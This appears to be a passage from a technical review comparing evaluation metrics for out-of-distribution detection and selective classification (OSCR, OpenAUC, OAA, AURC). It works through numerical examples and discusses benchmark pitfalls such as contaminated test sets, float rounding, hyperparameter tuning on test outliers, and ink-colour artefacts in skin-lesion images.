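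Detectors often differ in this respect. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) compared how well detectors separate a classifier's correct answers from its mistakes. OOD detectors that do not use the softmax had AUROCs ranging from about 8 points below that of MSP down to 50%. Suppose that, among ID inputs, A's detector rejects only mistakes and B's rejects at random. The gap grows to 7.8 points, and B needs an OOD share of 49% at equal costs, or 8.9% at $c=10$. If instead A's detector rejects ID inputs at random and B's rejects only mistakes, both systems accept and mislabel 19.0% of ID inputs, and B is better whenever there are any OOD inputs. A team can avoid the assumption by counting the mislabelled inputs that each system accepts.

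### Metrics that count correct labels and rejected outliers

The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which Dhamija and colleagues designed in 2018, makes this count at every threshold $\lambda$. It plots the correct classification rate against the share of OOD inputs accepted:

$$\text{CCR}(\lambda)=P\big(\hat y=y,\;S(x_{\text{ID}})\ge\lambda\big),\qquad \text{FPR}(\lambda)=P\big(S(x_{\text{OOD}})\ge\lambda\big)$$

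In the original version, $S$ is the softmax probability. Unlike the ROC curve behind AUROC, this curve counts an accepted ID input only if the classifier labels it correctly, so it ends at the classifier's accuracy instead of 100%. A has a CCR of 76.0% at an FPR of 50%, and B has a CCR of 72.2% at an FPR of 42%. These two points do not rank the classifiers, since A has a higher CCR but also a higher FPR.

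Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, complain that many publications reduce the OSCR curve to one number without explaining how they computed it. *OpenAUC* (2022) supplies an exact definition of the area under such a curve:

$$\text{OpenAUC}=P\big(\hat y=y,\;S(x_{\text{ID}})>S(x_{\text{OOD}})\big)=a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}$$

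A pair of ID and OOD inputs counts only if the classifier labels the ID input correctly and ranks it above the OOD input. The score is therefore the accuracy $a$ times the AUROC on correctly labelled inputs. If A's accuracy is 80% and B's is 76%, B needs a higher AUROC on those inputs to match A's score, for example 90.0% against 85.5%.

OpenAUC can reverse a ranking by AUROC even when two classifiers are equally accurate. Classifier C, from the opening example, gives its four ID inputs confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and mislabels only the last. It gives its OOD inputs confidences of 0.97, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. Classifier D gives the same confidences, except that its highest OOD confidence is 0.92, and it mislabels only the ID input at 0.99.

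| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| AUROC | 75% | 81% |
| CCR when one OOD input in four passes | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAUC | 62.5% | 56% |

D separates ID from OOD inputs better than C, but its most confident answer is wrong, and its OSCR curve is never above C's. Adding or multiplying accuracy and AUROC would not reveal this problem. If D's highest OOD confidence were 0.97, like C's, both classifiers would have an accuracy and an AUROC of 75%, but D's OpenAUC would be only 50%. *OpenAUC* notes as a limitation that the area it measures covers every rate of accepted OOD inputs, including rates far too high for a self-driving car. For such uses, it suggests taking only the part of the area where few OOD inputs are accepted.

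These metrics treat every accepted OOD input as a mistake. That is right for unknown classes but not for covariate shift, where an unusual image may show a known class and get the right label. Wang and colleagues proposed Outlier-Aware Accuracy (OAA) for this case:

$$\text{OAA}(\lambda)=\frac{N_{\text{accepted, label right}}+N_{\text{OOD, rejected, label wrong}}}{N_{\text{ID}}+N_{\text{OOD}}}$$

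The numerator of OAA counts accepted images from either source that the classifier labels correctly, and rejected OOD images that it would have mislabelled. If all the OOD inputs belong to unknown classes, OAA at a threshold of 0.80 is 75% for C and 62.5% for D.

Wang and colleagues average OAA over all thresholds. On their large benchmarks, with the maximum logit as the score, ordinary training had a higher average AUROC than ARPL, an open-set method that learns points far from every training class (79.33% against 76.47%). Mean OAA was 0.658 for ordinary training and 0.660 for ARPL, a difference too small to show that ARPL is better, but ordinary training no longer has the advantage it had in AUROC. The ranking of scores also depends on the metric. On the ordinarily trained networks, energy has a higher AUROC than MSP (79.35% against 78.11%) but a lower mean OAA (0.655 against 0.661).

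### Risk, coverage and the option to decline

Selective classification allows a classifier to decline some inputs and judges it by the answers it gives. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and risk is the share of accepted inputs on which the system is wrong. To summarise all thresholds, sort the $N$ test inputs from the most to the least ID-like, and let $e_i$ be 1 if accepting the $i$-th input would be a mistake and 0 otherwise. *ShiftGuard* (2026) writes the area under the risk-coverage curve as

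$$\text{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k,\qquad R_k=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i$$

A lower AURC is better. If mislabelled ID inputs and all accepted OOD inputs count as mistakes, C has an AURC of 39.7% and D 62.0%, which again reverses their order by AUROC. The difference is large because D's error comes first in the sorted list and so raises the risk at every coverage.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends AURC for any method meant to catch a classifier's mistakes, because a method can improve it by either preventing mistakes or detecting them. One comparison is between ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the correct class, and a baseline that averages the softmax over 50 passes with randomly switched-off units. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.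 But the baseline had a more accurate classifier and a better (lower) AURC on CIFAR-100 test images, 6.7% against 7.3%.

In Jaeger and colleagues' wider benchmark, softmax-based scores were best or close to best on ordinary test images and on altered images of known classes. Scores from OOD research had a clear advantage only on far-OOD data. When Jaeger and colleagues test on unknown classes, they leave out ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong to concentrate on detection, but a team choosing a complete system should keep those inputs in.

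AURC counts an accepted OOD input as no worse than an ordinary misclassification. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* adds a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and computes the area under the curve of

$$R(\lambda)=\frac{(1-w)\,N_{\text{ID, accepted, label wrong}}+w\,N_{\text{OOD, accepted}}}{N_{\text{accepted}}}$$

An accepted OOD input then costs $w/(1-w)$ times as much as a mislabelled ID input. The experiments compared MSP on an ordinary CIFAR-100 network with a network that had an extra class for outliers. With house numbers as OOD data, the extra class raised AUROC from 62.9% to 77.2%. The areas under the risk curve, when half of the test inputs were OOD, depended on the weight:

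| $w$ | Relative cost of an accepted OOD input | MSP | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.261 | 0.296 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.318 | 0.287 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.350 | 0.282 |

When the two kinds of error are weighted equally, the method with the much lower AUROC has the lower risk. The comparison is not exact, because the AUROCs come from networks trained with a different mixture of ID images and outliers. The result also depends on the share of OOD inputs in the test. At $w=0.75$, the extra class had the lower risk when 75% of inputs were OOD (0.460 against 0.501), but a slightly higher risk when 25% were (0.175 against 0.171).

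With explicit costs $c_{\text{in}}$ for rejecting an ID input and $c_{\text{out}}$ for accepting an OOD one, the optimal rule described earlier rejects $x$ when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\Big(1-\max_y p(y\mid x)\Big)+c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}>c_{\text{in}}$$

With $c_{\text{in}}=0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}}=0.2$, an image with a confidence of 0.95 and a density ratio of 0.1 gives 0.055, so the system accepts it. Raising the ratio to 0.5 gives 0.135, and lowering the confidence to 0.80 instead gives 0.16, so the system rejects the image in either case.

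*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* approximated this rule by combining MSP with an OOD score from the same ordinary network. On house numbers, at $w=0.75$, the area fell from 0.318 to 0.204, well below the result for the extra class. On textures, it rose from 0.350 to 0.461 because the combined score ranked textures as more ID-like than real ID images. A better acceptance rule can reduce the area more than retraining the classifier does, but a rule that uses a poor OOD score can increase it.

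### Faults that create or hide a trade-off

Even a well-chosen metric is misleading if the OOD test set contains objects from the training classes, which a good classifier should recognise. Some OOD test sets do. Suppose such images make up 20% of an OOD set, and two classifiers each accept 20% of the true outliers as in-distribution. If the more accurate classifier also accepts 95% of the images with known objects and the other accepts only 85%, their measured FPR95s are 35% and 33%. The more accurate classifier then appears to be the worse detector because it recognised more of the known objects.

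*In or Out?* (2023) introduced NINCO to remove this error for ImageNet. Every image was inspected by hand to exclude known objects, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). On clean test sets, many detectors worked better than earlier results had suggested. Many combinations of detector and classifier still failed even simple checks, so a comparison of classifiers that uses only one detector may reflect a poor match between that detector and one of the classifiers.

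ImageNet has the opposite error, with some OOD images counted as ID. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) collects 655 of them from the 50,000-image validation set used to measure accuracy, or 1.3% of the set. An ordinary test allows a detector to reject 5% of the ID images, and a perfect detector would use about a quarter of that allowance on these mislabeled ones. They are also hard to detect. On one strong network, the best of 21 detectors wrongly accepted 65.0% of them, compared with 16.9% of NINCO images.

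Rounding can make accurate networks look like poor detectors. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, so they round numbers very close to 1 to exactly 1. With two classes, logit gaps of 18 and 25 both give a confidence of exactly 1, so MSP cannot rank the two inputs. Jaeger and colleagues found that this affected a vision transformer with 98.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 far more than it affected a less accurate convolutional network. Computing the softmax with 64 bits raised the transformer's AUROC for separating correct answers from mistakes from 85.85% to 94.90%, while the convolutional network's stayed at 93.73%. The same rounding can affect OOD detection with MSP.

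Tuning on the test outliers favours methods with many settings. Suppose 20 settings of a detector are equally good, with a true AUROC of 85%, and independent measurement errors have a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will score about 86.9% on average, almost two points higher than an equally good detector with no settings. The chosen setting may also do poorly on other outliers. Wang and colleagues found that the best clipping percentile for ReAct differs between OOD sets. Bisgin and colleagues found that most methods did well on outlier classes they had seen in training but tended to do poorly on new ones. A team should therefore choose settings using outliers from a different source than those in the final test.

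Comparing single training runs can also make a trade-off appear where there is none. Wan and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 0.30 points for accuracy on CIFAR-10, which means the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $0.30\sqrt2$, or 0.42 points. A gap of 0.8 points could therefore be due to chance. Results vary more on some datasets. Jaeger and colleagues used ten runs instead of their usual five for a set of tissue images because the results were so unstable.

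### Artefacts in medical images

A test set can also favour one detector through a detail that its designers did not think to vary, such as the colour of an artefact. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using photographs without ink marks or colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors on photographs that contained these artefacts, using 25 random seeds. Most detectors worked better when the artefact was similar in colour to the lesions. When the colour was different, feature-based detectors lost 7.1 points of AUROC on average, and detectors based on the network's outputs lost 1.5.

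The colour of the ink can reverse the ranking of two detectors. On red ink, which resembles the lesions, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of about 86%, and GradNorm, a score based on gradients, had about 76%. On green, purple and black ink, GradNorm had 72% and the nearest-neighbour score 70%. To check that colour was the cause, Anthony and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays, in which the heart appears bright, and added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, it detected dark squares better.

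They found only limited evidence that the effect is a trade-off, in which a classifier that stays accurate despite an artefact need not represent it as unusual. Across ink colours, the loss of accuracy had a correlation of only 0.39 with the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score. Purple ink lowered accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9, although both are among the harder colours to detect, so the networks were neither robust to these marks nor good at detecting them.

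Randomly changing the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images produced an apparent trade-off, but its size and direction depended on the detector, the ink and the strength of the changes. The table lists differences in percentage points relative to training without these image changes.

| Change in training | Accuracy | Nearest neighbour, red ink | Nearest neighbour, other ink | ReAct, red ink | ReAct, other ink |
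|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | −0.1 | +4.5 | +7.2 | −1.4 | +5.0 |
| Heavy | −5.5 | +2.2 | +7.5 | −8.6 | +8.2 |

With the nearest-neighbour score, heavy changes improve detection but lower accuracy by 5.5 points. Light changes lower accuracy by only 0.1 point, and they improve detection almost as much on other ink and more on red ink. A study that tested only heavy changes would therefore overstate how much accuracy must be lost to improve detection. With ReAct, heavy changes reduce both accuracy and detection on red ink.

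Anthony and colleagues avoided the loss of accuracy by changing only the detector. They removed the five directions in feature space that responded most to an artefact's colour, which narrowed the gap in detection between ink colours for several feature-based detectors. They chose these directions using photographs of colour charts rather than the ink images.
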